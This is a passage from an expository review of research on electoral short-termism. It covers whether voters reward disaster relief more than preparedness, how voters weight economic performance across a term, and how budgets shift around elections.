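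Part of the disagreement may come from different measures of electoral success. Gootjes, de Haan and Jong-A-Pin, in *Do fiscal rules constrain political budget cycles?*, note that Klomp and de Haan looked at support for all the parties in government, rather than for the prime minister's party alone. In a coalition, a junior partner might get the credit for a new benefit while the prime minister gets the blame for its cost. The two studies also use different budget measures, since Klomp and de Haan tried to isolate the part of the deficit that was due to the election. Together, the studies give a finance minister reason to expect a small gain from a well-aimed spending increase, but not to think that borrowing itself is popular.

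The voters in Klomp and de Haan's study seem to have given growth in the election year no more weight than growth in earlier years. In the baseline estimate, a point of growth in the election year added 0.13 points to a governing party's vote, and a point on the average growth rate of the earlier years added 0.48. In a four-year term, raising the average of three years by a point takes three extra points of growth, so each added about 0.16, slightly more than a point in the election year. Voters' emphasis on recent growth may be less universal than the American research suggests, although researchers have studied voters elsewhere much less.

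### Disaster relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied federal disaster spending using data from almost every American county for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief and preparedness. Relief is money that arrives after a disaster, mostly as payments to individuals, such as farmers who have lost a crop. Preparedness covers flood control, protection against beach erosion, training for firefighters, and plans for earthquakes and hurricanes.

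Relief spending was larger throughout, and the gap grew. The figures below cover the three fiscal years before each election, in 2008 dollars. They exclude grants to fire departments, which grew sharply after the September 2001 attacks and had more to do with terrorism.

| Election | Relief per person | Relief per dollar of damage | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $0.11 | $1.41 |
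| 1992 | $7.20 | $0.06 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $0.16 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $0.21 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.59 | $0.53 |

Healy and Malhotra in effect compared each county with itself at other elections, adjusting for the national swing, the damage the county had suffered and how it had voted in the previous election. An unusually high vote share for the president's party after an unusually large amount of relief counts as a reward.

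Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share. By this estimate, raising relief by 1% over a four-year term would cost about $122 million and win about 0.0045 percentage points of the vote. With 100 million people voting, that is 4,500 votes, at roughly $27,000 each. Jowei Chen's separate study of the 2004 Florida hurricanes had estimated $21,000 a vote in politically moderate precincts.

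Voters did not detectably reward preparedness. The estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error includes a small reward, but not one even a sixth as large as the reward for relief.

This comparison uses equal percentage increases in the two kinds of spending, but the preparedness budget was only about a sixteenth the size of the relief budget, so a 1% increase in it costs far less. Even if the votes gained from that increase were too few to detect, preparedness could still win as many votes per dollar as relief. The estimates suggest that it wins fewer, but they do not rule this out.

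Relief may follow votes as well as attract them. A county received about 1.8% more relief for every extra percentage point it had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra take past votes into account. This deals with counties that have always been loyal, but works less well for those that are becoming friendlier to the president's party and attract money for that reason.

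### The $15 estimate

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness from how much it reduced later damage. Counties that had prepared more over the previous two presidential terms suffered less damage in the next one, after controlling for past damage and relief. On average, 1% more preparedness was associated with 0.105% less damage.

Damage averaged $47.0 billion per four-year cycle, so a 0.105% saving is $49.4 million. Total preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so 1% of it costs $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by that cost gives $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent, within a single presidential term.

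A levee lasts longer than one four-year term, so the paper also counts the savings from later terms. It assumes that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that the protection wears out at 6% a year, so each term's savings are worth about two-thirds of the previous term's. In today's money, the dollar saves about $5.00 in the first term, $3.40 in the second and $2.30 in the third, for a total of about $15 over all terms.

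The figure is now standard in writing about disasters, but it often appears without its margin of error. The usual statistical range around the 0.105% estimate corresponds to about $3 to $27 per dollar. The figure is also an average for projects that governments chose, so if they do the most urgent ones first, the next project will be worth less. Even a return of about $3 per dollar would be a very good investment. Spending one more dollar per person on preparedness in 2000 would have cost $291 million and, by the central estimate, left the country better off by about $4 billion.

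### Why was there no reward?

Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that short memory or impatience explains why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Relief in the year before the election won about as many votes per dollar as relief over the last three years, so voters were not simply reacting to the most recent payments. About 45% of preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so it was clear which president was responsible, but voters did not reward those projects either. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in the specific sense that they don't want to pay for disasters that have not happened yet.

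Voters did not reward bigger projects either, which they might have done if they had simply failed to notice the small ones. But size is a rough measure of visibility, since an expensive drainage scheme can get less news coverage than a single helicopter rescue, and the study had no data on coverage.

The only explanation that found some support is that voters respond to who receives the money. They rewarded disaster relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris from public roads. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending was paid to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward that as well. Their apparent preference for relief over prevention may therefore be, at least in part, a preference for direct payments over public works.

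Government spending does not always keep incumbents in office. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. News coverage had focused on the bungled rescue, and voters may have formed their opinion before most of the money arrived.

### Does prevention ever win votes?

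Later researchers have mostly accepted Healy and Malhotra's numbers but disputed how to interpret them. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured what incumbents gained from spending but not whether voters wanted it. Voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster. They might want prevention just as much and be willing to reward it, but never learn that a president has funded any. Surveys suggest that support for prevention is strong.

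Gilens and colleagues also studied ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy. In a national database, they found that measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as measures on other subjects. Voters deciding on a ballot measure don't have to find out what the government has done or which politician deserves the credit.

In 2006, California voters approved Proposition 1E, which allowed the state to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, most of it for levees in the Central Valley. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. This suggests that voters don't care only about relief after a disaster, or only about money for themselves.

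On the other hand, the measure came a year after Katrina, and its supporters made Katrina their main argument. Such interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, when voters there were asked a somewhat different question, only 2% put hurricane protection first. People who draft ballot measures presumably also avoid the ones they expect to lose, so the pass rate probably overstates support for prevention a little, as it would for any subject.

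There is less evidence on whether prevention wins votes for politicians. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency tried to make preparedness more visible with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the agency did not choose the communities at random and they may have differed from others in other ways.

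*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) describes suggestive evidence from Brazil. In a 2018 study by Francisco Cavalcanti, voters who had been through a drought rewarded the president's party for both relief and earlier preparedness, but the reward for relief was larger and held up better under different methods. Hartmann's explanation is that voters value successful prevention about as much as successful relief, but expect prevention to succeed less often. Such voters may not suspect corruption, unlike those in Gailmard and Patty's model.

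In one large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election, most residents surveyed thought that government policy had left their neighbourhood either more or less prepared. Gilens and colleagues note that these views correlated with how residents felt about keeping the mayor. Voters may therefore hold a government responsible for preparation after a flood, but this is a much less certain prospect for a politician than handing out relief.

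### How long does gratitude last?

In August 2002, weeks before a federal election, the River Elbe flooded large parts of eastern Germany. Gerhard Schröder's government responded with a very large aid programme. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), by Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, compares flooded areas with others before and after the flood, and estimates that the response added about seven percentage points to the Social Democrats' vote share in the flooded areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009. Hartmann cites the study as evidence that the rewards for relief can last several years.

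This is one of the few direct measurements of how fast voters forget. If gratitude falls to a quarter of its initial strength in three years, it loses about 37% each year. That is a continuous rate of about 46%, just below the lowest of the later estimates that Findley cites. At that rate, a government can still earn some support for good work early in a term, but the same response three years before an election would gain it less than two points instead of seven. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their figures as an upper bound, since a dramatic flood and a generous response are about the best conditions for gratitude.

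Cash payments can produce similar gratitude without a disaster. In 2005, a new government in Uruguay introduced a monthly payment for poor households, using a score based on household characteristics to decide who qualified. Families just below the cut-off received the money but were otherwise almost identical to those just above it. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared the two groups in *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011). Families that received the payment were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the difference persisted after the payments ended. These were survey answers, and people may express more support for a government to an interviewer than they show when they vote.

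In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (2020), Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera found that two very large programmes in Mexico had no effect on support for the incumbent party. One provided health insurance and the other paid cash to poor families. They had run a randomised experiment on the insurance programme themselves. For the cash programme, they corrected and reanalysed data from earlier studies that had reached opposite conclusions.

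The difference may be due to who could claim credit. In Uruguay, a new government had created the scheme, so families could easily connect the money with the change of government. The Mexican programmes had support across the major parties and followed fixed rules that gave incumbents no discretion over who benefited, so beneficiaries had no particular reason to thank the party in power. If this is right, rules that stop politicians from choosing who benefits also reduce what they can gain from a programme, and well-designed long-term policies are likely to have such rules. But the two studies differ in outcomes and methods as well as country, so this is only a plausible reading.

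Voters may even punish incumbents for success. In *Competence versus Priorities* (2021), Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Guillermo Toral report that good news about the quality of municipal schools in Brazil reduced support for the incumbent mayor. Mayors there are responsible for many schools, and the government publishes measures of school quality. The researchers found this effect both in election results, using places close to a cut-off, and in a field experiment.

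Parents with children in municipal schools predictably rewarded the mayor. The paper argues that other voters took good schools as a sign of where the mayor's attention and money had gone, and assumed that clinics or roads had received less. In Mani and Mukand's model, by contrast, voters neglect education because its results reveal little about a government's ability. The Brazilian voters saw a clear result, but many of them disliked what it implied about the mayor's priorities.

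### What a vote cannot show

If disaster relief wins votes and preparedness does not, an incumbent who wants to stay in office has an incentive to favour relief, whether voters are impatient, badly informed or suspicious. Election results are good evidence of this incentive because the incumbent needs votes, and people who tell an interviewer that they support levees may still choose a candidate based on abortion or the price of petrol.

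Anyone who hopes to change the incentive needs to know voters' reasons, and election results are poor evidence of them. A voter makes one choice between candidates who differ on hundreds of matters. County figures are even less informative, since they do not show who changed their mind. If the president's party gains a point after a hurricane, relief may have converted some opponents or persuaded supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. Chen's Florida study found signs that the effect of relief varied greatly depending on who received it. Relief won the Republican president about one vote for every $7,000 spent in Republican precincts, but no votes in Democratic precincts.

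The absence of a reward for preparedness is especially hard to interpret. Voters may not have heard of a new floodwall, may think it was a waste of money, or may like it but credit the governor. Healy and Malhotra tested the last explanation and found that governors got no significant reward for federal spending either. Publicity would help with voters who hadn't heard of the floodwall, but it might make matters worse with those who thought it was a waste of money.

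Election results also reflect only what governments have tried. Federal spending on preparedness was less than a third of relief spending in all five American elections, and by 2004, excluding grants to fire departments, it was about 1% of relief spending. No president in those years sought a second term on the strength of a serious prevention programme, so the results cannot show how such a president would have done.

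## Experiments and surveys with voters and politicians

Experiments are more likely than election results to reveal voters' reasons, because researchers can randomly vary one feature of a track record or proposal and see whether people's answers change.

### Judging a term by its end

Political scientists had two standard explanations for recency weighting, that voters forget the early years of a term or that they consider the election year more informative than the others. Healy and Lenz tested both in more than two dozen surveys and experiments between March 2010 and July 2012, according to a news release about the work, *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (Maclay, 2014). Neither explanation was well supported. When asked how they judge a president's economic record, people said they gave all four years roughly equal weight, with a little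 extra for the recent ones.

In experiments that Lenz describes, participants looked at graphs of economic conditions in each year of a president's term, without knowing which president it was, and then rated the economy under that president. Their ratings depended heavily on the final year. When participants were also given total growth over the term, they no longer gave the final year extra weight.

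The total makes such a difference because it is hard to see without multiplying the yearly growth rates. Suppose incomes grow by 4, 3, 2 and 0% under one president, and by −1, 0, 1 and 4% under another. The second term ends better, but incomes rise by about 9% over the first term and only 4% over the second. Without the total, people seem to judge the term by how it ended and not notice that they have answered a different question, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "attribute substitution". Similarly, colonoscopy patients can remember the whole procedure as less painful if the doctor adds a period of mild pain at the end.

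Lenz looked for the same habit in a 2012 poll, described in his article for YouGov. Respondents rated the American economy on a four-point scale for 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days", and for the whole period since 2008. A rating one point higher for "these days" was associated with a rating 0.44 points higher for the whole period, compared with only 0.15 for 2011. This was a survey rather than an experiment, and some respondents may have taken "these days" to cover much of Barack Obama's term. The pattern remained when Lenz controlled for party and approval of Obama, so it was probably not just the result of Obama's supporters rating every period highly.

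The habit does not seem to be limited to Americans. In *Digging into the Pocketbook*, Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017) matched Swedish voters' survey answers to their income records, and survey experiments showed the same bias towards the final year. Timothy Hellwig and Dani Marinova, writing on an LSE blog, reached a different conclusion about American voters. They randomly assigned respondents a question about the economy over either the past year or a longer period. The period made no systematic difference to the link between people's answers and their votes, and they concluded that voters use both short-term and longer-term judgments. These findings conflict less than they appear to if people who are asked about the whole term answer largely with the present in mind, as in Lenz's poll, because the two questions should then predict votes about equally well.

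Healy and Lenz recommend that government statistical agencies publish total growth over the term alongside each new figure, since journalists generally report data in the form they receive it. Maclay cites other researchers' estimates that voters would have elected a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000 if they had acted on four years of economic performance. The remedy is less certain to work outside a survey. Participants saw one clear number just before they gave their rating. In a campaign, each party would quote whichever number suited it, and many voters would see neither number.

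Even if it worked, the remedy would do little for a project that pays off after the vote.

### Paying people to judge well

Voters might be forgiven for poor memory and missing statistics, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012), Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz therefore gave people a financial reason to judge carefully. Participants recruited online received payments over a series of rounds from an "allocator", who stood in for an incumbent. Partway through, they chose whether to keep the allocator for the remaining rounds or take a new one. Payments went up and down by chance, so the average of all payments so far was the best guide to how generous the allocator was. The researchers told participants this, and anyone who ignored it could expect to earn less.

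Many participants still gave too much weight to recent rounds, especially if they learned about the choice only shortly before they made it. Those who had more notice did better, perhaps because they knew to keep track. In a second experiment, participants won or lost a lottery unrelated to the allocator, and the result still affected whether they kept the allocator. In a third, rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance made people rely more on that performance, even though they knew that all the rounds counted equally.

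These results weaken the case that recency weighting is sensible. Achen's defence of discounting a first year does not apply here, because an allocator inherits nothing from a predecessor. But the experiment differs greatly from an election, with no parties or news coverage and only small payments. It is good evidence that people find this sort of judgment difficult, but weaker evidence of how large the bias is when they choose a government.

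### Impatience or distrust

Voters who judge past performance poorly may still be willing to pay now for future benefits. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested this with a proposal to reform Social Security, the American public pension programme. Respondents read a short brief explaining that the programme would eventually run short of money, and that the government would then have to raise taxes and cut benefits by $300 a year each. The reform would impose a much smaller tax rise and benefit cut immediately and save the proceeds. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether respondents read that the shortfall was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

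*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details of the first wave, which surveyed 1,067 adults in February 2008. The reform was unpopular whatever its timing. Average support was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost 23% of respondents gave the most hostile answer to all three questions about it, while just under 4% gave the most favourable answer to all three. Where the size of the benefit stayed the same, support was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was five years away, which is about the same as the gap in support between people with and without a college degree.

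However, respondents did not entirely believe the dates. When the researchers asked them afterwards when the trouble would come, the median estimate was 20 years among those who had read 40 and six among those who had read five. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a perceived extra delay of about 14 years instead of 35, and the negative effect might have been larger if respondents had believed the dates.

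Voters might discount a distant benefit because they are impatient, barely notice it, or doubt that it will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign of impatience, and inattention cannot be the whole explanation because a summary of the benefits stayed on the screen while respondents answered. Trust in the government did matter, since respondents who trusted it to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for the earlier benefit, while those with little trust were very sensitive to the delay.

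Distrust of government can look like impatience. Suppose a voter cares as much about 2060 as about next year, but thinks there is a 3% chance each year that some government will cancel a project or raid its funds. The project costs 1 and returns 2. If the return is due in five years, the voter thinks it has an 86% chance of arriving, so it is worth about 1.7 and the voter supports the project. If it is due in 40 years, the chance is 30%, so the return is worth only about 0.6 and the voter opposes the project. Urging this voter to care more about future generations would not change the decision, because the voter already values the distant future as much as next year.

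Respondents may have disliked the delay simply because it made the reform a worse deal. They would pay for the reform every year until the shortfall arrived, so a longer delay meant paying for 40 years instead of five for the same benefit. Jacobs and Matthews calculate that, at an interest rate of 2.9%, the benefit would have to be about 17 times larger to make up for the longer wait. This probably explains some of the effect, but people who trusted the government were offered the same terms and did not seem to mind the delay.

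Trust is harder to interpret than timing because the researchers could not assign it at random, and trusting people may differ from others in many ways. Jacobs and Matthews checked whether trusting people ignored the dates because they had skimmed the brief, and found that they spent as long on it as everyone else. The researchers also tested uncertainty directly by telling some respondents, chosen at random, that experts thought the plan would be easy to carry out. This barely changed how likely people in the first wave thought the reform was to succeed. But Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that calling the reform a "simple matter of bookkeeping" significantly reduced the effect of timing.

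Trust may not matter in every setting. When other researchers had people choose between policies that differed in several ways at once, they only slightly preferred early benefits, and this preference did not depend on political trust. People comparing several features may think less about whether a promise will last than people who have just read a page about Social Security's finances. Both results are evidence against the theory that voters do not care about the future.

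If distrust is the obstacle, the design of a policy should affect its popularity. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that two design changes made Americans more willing to pay higher taxes, though neither made the benefits arrive sooner. People were more willing to pay for education and the environment if the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government would oversee the project instead of Congress.

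### How much would voters spend on prevention?

Voters may want governments to prepare for disasters even though, in Healy and Malhotra's data, relief won votes and preparedness did not. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief afterwards. Among respondents who had no extra information, the median share for preparedness was 48%. The actual federal share from 1985 to 2010 was 3%, according to *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a news release about the study.

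Imprecise polling can't explain a gap this wide, but the 48% may overstate support for preparedness. A person with no strong opinion and two boxes to fill in may well split the money evenly. The question also didn't say whose taxes would provide the $100 million. The survey is better evidence that most people don't object to preparedness than that they want to multiply its budget by sixteen.

Bechtel and Mannino found that people with more experience of disasters such as floods or tornadoes did not consistently favour preparedness. This was true whether they measured exposure by asking respondents what had happened to their households in the past ten years or by using records of injuries and economic damage where respondents lived. The survey gives little reason to expect that voters will learn the value of prevention as disasters become more common.

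Information affected respondents' choices more than experience did. A randomly chosen third of respondents read that greater investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated an average of $49.7 million to preparedness, compared with $44.4 million in the group that read nothing extra. Another third read about the government's ability to provide relief, which made no difference, presumably because everyone already knew about it. The effect of the Katrina figures was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and larger among people with weaker environmental views.

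But a gain of $5.3 million is small for such a strong message. Respondents had just read that prevention would have avoided 93% of the cost of one of the worst disasters in American history, and they still put about half the money into relief. Some may have doubted the figure, or felt that a government must help victims regardless of what it did to prevent the disaster.

In a second experiment in the same survey, the exact return on a project had little effect on support. Respondents considered a dam on a river that flooded once every ten years. The dam would save the town about $20 million in the next flood, and its cost was randomly set at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Cutting the cost from $14 million to $2 million triples the net saving from one flood, from $6 million to $18 million, but it raised support by less than five points, from about 63 to 68 on a scale that runs up to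 100. A cost of $8 million made no clear difference. Voters like this will back a reasonable project but give a government little extra reward for finding an excellent one.

Impatience played some part here, unlike in the Social Security study. The most patient respondents allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient, and their support for the dam was about six points higher. General questions about patience measure it imperfectly, though, because people who doubt they will ever receive a promised reward will also prefer something now.

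*Legislators Do Not Harness Voter Support for Disaster Preparedness* (2022), by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, compared voters with legislators. According to a policy brief on their work, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators responded to what they thought voters preferred, but were still more willing to spend on relief. They typically believed that the public cared more about relief. Information about what past disasters had cost a state could also increase voters' support for preparedness, even without a forecast of future damage. That fits with Bechtel and Mannino's results, since people do not learn what a flood cost the state by living through it.

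### A game about the next generation

Survey respondents have no money at stake. Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak studied the same problem with real money in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014). In their "intergenerational goods game", five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for a new group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. The players never meet the later groups and gain nothing by leaving them a full pool.

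The pool can sustain a total of 50 units, so a fair share for each of the five players is 10. About two-thirds of players took that or less, but when everyone chose individually, groups almost always destroyed the pool because a minority took far more. If four players take 10 and the fifth takes 20, for example, the total is 60, which exceeds the limit.

In another version, the players voted. Each proposed an amount to take, and everyone received the median proposal, which is the middle one when the five are ranked by size. If the proposals are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, the median is 10, so every player receives 10, including the one who proposed 20. The group takes 50 in total and the pool refills. Groups that voted preserved the resource consistently.

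Arithmetic explains most of the improvement. If two-thirds of all people are willing to take a sustainable share, a random group of five has a 13% chance of containing only such people, but a 79% chance of containing a majority of them. The voting groups did better than 79%. Hauser and colleagues think the vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, since they would have little reason to take less than 20 if they expected the pool to collapse anyway.

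The vote had to bind all five players. When it bound only three, the other two could take as much as they liked, and the pool usually did not last. If the three take 10 each and the other two take 20 each, the group takes 70. Even a majority that wants to protect the future can fail if others are free to spend what it saves. The sceptics in Jacobs and Matthews's survey had a similar worry about later politicians.

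The game shows that majority voting does not in itself favour the present, a stronger claim than any survey can support. It does so by leaving out most of what makes elections difficult. Players vote directly on the policy, as in a ballot measure, so they don't depend on an incumbent to carry it out. They know exactly how much they can take without depleting the pool, and it always refills on schedule, so they don't have to rely on a forecast that a minister may have inflated.

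### What politicians believe about voters

All this evidence concerns voters, but incumbents respond to what they think voters will do. Lucas, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 politicians in 11 countries for *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior* (2024) and surveyed more than 12,000 citizens, asking both groups to take positions on eight debates about how people vote. Politicians overwhelmingly held what political scientists call a "democratic realist" view, in which voters pay little attention to policy and judge governments crudely. Citizens thought better of voters and believed policy played a larger role in how people vote. The difference was much the same in every country.

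On economic voting in the United States, the politicians are probably closer to the truth than the citizens. Healy and Lenz's participants sincerely meant to judge the whole term but judged its end instead. Citizens who describe how they intend to vote will therefore give a more flattering account than politicians who have seen how they vote.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to keep putting money into a failing project because they had already spent a lot on it, and more attached to whatever option the researchers described as the current policy. The wording of a problem strongly affected the risks they would take. Their choices between rewards now and rewards later also differed from those of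 citizens. A government could therefore handle the future badly for reasons unrelated to the next election, and it would be a mistake to infer politicians' patience from polls of the public.

### How a wrong belief could keep itself going

Politicians' underestimation of voters could be enough to produce short-termism, even where voters would reward long-term projects. Suppose a new drainage scheme would win a mayor one point at the next election, but the mayor expects it to lose two. The mayor does not build it, so the election provides no evidence of the mistake. A challenger with the same belief will not promise it either. After the next flood, the mayor hands out relief, wins comfortably and takes the victory as proof that relief is what people want.

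In most formal models of elections, the incumbent understands the voters. An incumbent who misjudges them can favour visible short-term results even when voters are neither impatient nor forgetful.

Competition between parties ought to correct such mistakes eventually, since a politician who built the drains would gain votes, but a gain of one point is very hard to detect. The national swing might be six points in either direction, and the mayor has only one election to learn from. If a mayor built the drains and then lost in a bad year for the party, other politicians would see the loss as a warning against building them.

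The belief that voters will not reward long-term policy investment might be self-fulfilling. Politicians who hold it will tend to abandon what their predecessors started. Voters who see this happen have good reason to doubt the next promise, and so become less willing to pay for it. Politicians then find that long-term policies really are unpopular. A trust fund that governments cannot easily spend on other things might break this cycle, but a campaign to make voters care more about the future would not address their distrust.

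Some direct evidence supports the first step. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas reported in 2023 that politicians prioritize short-term considerations if they believe citizens want them to. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor also found that legislators responded to what they thought voters preferred. These beliefs may be partly an excuse, since a politician who likes quick results will find it convenient to think that voters do too.

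Whether the belief is mistaken is much less certain. Most of the evidence that it is mistaken comes from surveys in which nobody argues against the policy. No rival told Bechtel and Mannino's respondents that the dam was a favor to a contractor, or that the money would be better spent on schools. Jacobs and Matthews found that delay and distrust reduced support most when respondents were encouraged to think about their own short-term costs, as an opponent would encourage them to do. Most of their respondents also opposed the pension reform even when its benefits would arrive within five years. A legislator who left Social Security alone because of that result would not obviously have misjudged the voters.

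## Budgets and growth around election dates

Politicians act on what they believe voters reward, though they may be wrong. Budgets and election dates are on record, so researchers can check whether spending, deficits, growth and unemployment follow the electoral calendar without asking anyone about motives.

A large deficit in one election year is weak evidence that the election caused it. The government might have borrowed because of a recession, or it might borrow heavily every year. Most researchers therefore use panel data, which cover many countries over many years.

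### How a panel study isolates an election

The equation that de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023) use in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies* is typical. In words, it is

budget = β₀ × last year's budget + β₁ × election + β₂ × controls + country + year + luck

where "budget" is a figure such as the deficit, as a share of GDP. The country term is a constant that absorbs whatever is permanent about a place, such as a habit of heavy borrowing. The year term absorbs shocks that hit every country at once, such as the financial crisis of 2008. The controls include growth, inflation and public debt, and last year's budget is there because budgets change slowly. What the researchers want to know is β₁, the part that goes with elections.

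Suppose a country's deficit rises from 3% to 5% of GDP in an election year, while deficits elsewhere rise by 1.5 points because of a recession. The election could account for the remaining half point. A difference that small could easily be chance in a single case, so the equation averages over hundreds of elections.

The month of the election also matters. If a country votes in March and the researcher marks the whole calendar year as an election year, nine months of that year come after the vote. De Haan and colleagues use a weighting that Robert Franzese proposed in 2000. For a March election, the election year counts as 3/12 and the year before it as 9/12. For a November election, the weights are 11/12 and 1/12.

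A more serious problem is that many governments choose when to hold the vote. Prime ministers usually call early elections when the economy is strong. Strong growth brings in tax revenue and shrinks the deficit, which can hide a giveaway. It also makes the election appear to have caused the boom, when the boom led to the election. The bias can also run the other way, since some early elections follow the collapse of a government during a budget crisis, when the deficit is already large.

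Researchers usually separate regular elections from early ones as a precaution. In *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026) found a budget cycle only around regular elections. This would make sense if governments plan their giveaways, because a government that expected another two years in office has had no time to prepare. But early elections tend to happen in unusual circumstances, so the absence of a cycle around them is hard to interpret.

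### Growth and unemployment

Alberto Alesina, Gerald Cohen and Nouriel Roubini studied 18 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in *Macroeconomic Policy and Elections in OECD Democracies* (1992), one of the best-known early tests of political business cycles. They found very little sign that growth rose or unemployment fell before elections, but some evidence that monetary policy was looser in election years and budgets were looser before elections. Inflation jumped after the vote.

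Nordhaus's model predicts the jump in inflation, but the boom it predicts beforehand is missing. The stimulus may have been too small or too badly timed to affect output. Alesina and colleagues also suggest that governments may hold down the prices they control, such as rail fares, until the election is over. That would produce the same jump without any stimulus.

In *Electoral Business Cycles in OECD Countries* (2012), Brandice Canes-Wrone and Jee-Kwang Park offer another reason for the missing pre-election boom. A company considering a new factory may want to know who will set taxes and regulations for the next few years. If the parties are far apart and the race is close, it makes sense to wait, especially when the investment would be expensive to undo. In quarterly data for ten countries from 1975 to 2006, Canes-Wrone and Park found that private fixed investment fell before elections.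 As they had predicted, the fall depended on how close the race was and how much the parties disagreed.

A fall of this kind could easily hide a stimulus. If private investment makes up 18% of GDP and drops by 3%, it takes about half a point off GDP. Government spending that added half a point would then have no visible effect on total GDP. When Canes-Wrone and Park removed private investment from GDP, the remainder rose before elections.

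The result is more convincing because the theory predicted in advance which component should fall and in which elections. Without that prediction, removing one component because the total shows no effect would normally be suspicious. But voters experience the whole economy, so if businesses hold back as the government spends, an incumbent gets little of the election-year growth that American voters seem to reward. The stimulus may only prevent a slowdown.

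### How much budgets move

The evidence on budgets is stronger. In *Political Budget Cycles* (2006), Shi and Svensson found that deficits rose in election years by almost 1% of GDP on average, and by more in developing countries than in rich ones. Later estimates are mostly smaller. In its April 2024 *Fiscal Monitor*, the International Monetary Fund put the average increase at 0.3% of GDP, with spending about 0.2 points higher and revenue about 0.1 points lower.

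| Study | Sample | Election-year change, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and Svensson | 85 countries, 1975–95 | Deficit up by almost 1 |
| de Haan and colleagues | 104 emerging and developing economies, 1993–2022 | Deficit before interest payments up by 0.6 |
| IMF | 173 economies, 1990–2020 | Deficit up by 0.3 |
| Afonso and colleagues | 27 EU members, 2000–24 | Spending before interest payments up by 0.5, revenue unchanged |

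These amounts are modest for a national budget but substantial for anyone trying to win votes. In an economy the size of Britain's, 0.3% of GDP is nearly £9 billion.

The average may also hide large differences between countries. Brender and Drazen, in *Where Does the Political Budget Cycle Really Come From?*, argue that new democracies account for the cycle that other researchers had found in larger groups of countries. The version they published in 2005 covers 68 democracies and counts a country as new for its first four competitive elections. When they removed those elections, the cycle disappeared. They suggest that voters in new democracies lack experience of elections, or the information that voters elsewhere use to recognise a giveaway.

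This overlaps with Shi and Svensson's model, in which uninformed voters make the cycle larger. Poor countries, new democracies and countries with a weak press are often the same countries, so it is hard to tell from cross-country data which factor matters.

Comparing regions within one country holds the constitution and the national economy constant. Akhmed Akhmedov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied elections in Russia's regions in *Opportunistic Political Cycles* (2004), when Russian democracy was about ten years old. They found a sizeable cycle, which was smaller in regions with freer media, more transparent government and better-informed voters. Regions with a free press no doubt differ in other ways too, such as wealth or education. Still, de Haan and colleagues cite cross-country work with similar results, including a 2017 study by Linda Veiga and co-authors in which media freedom weakened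 the cycle.

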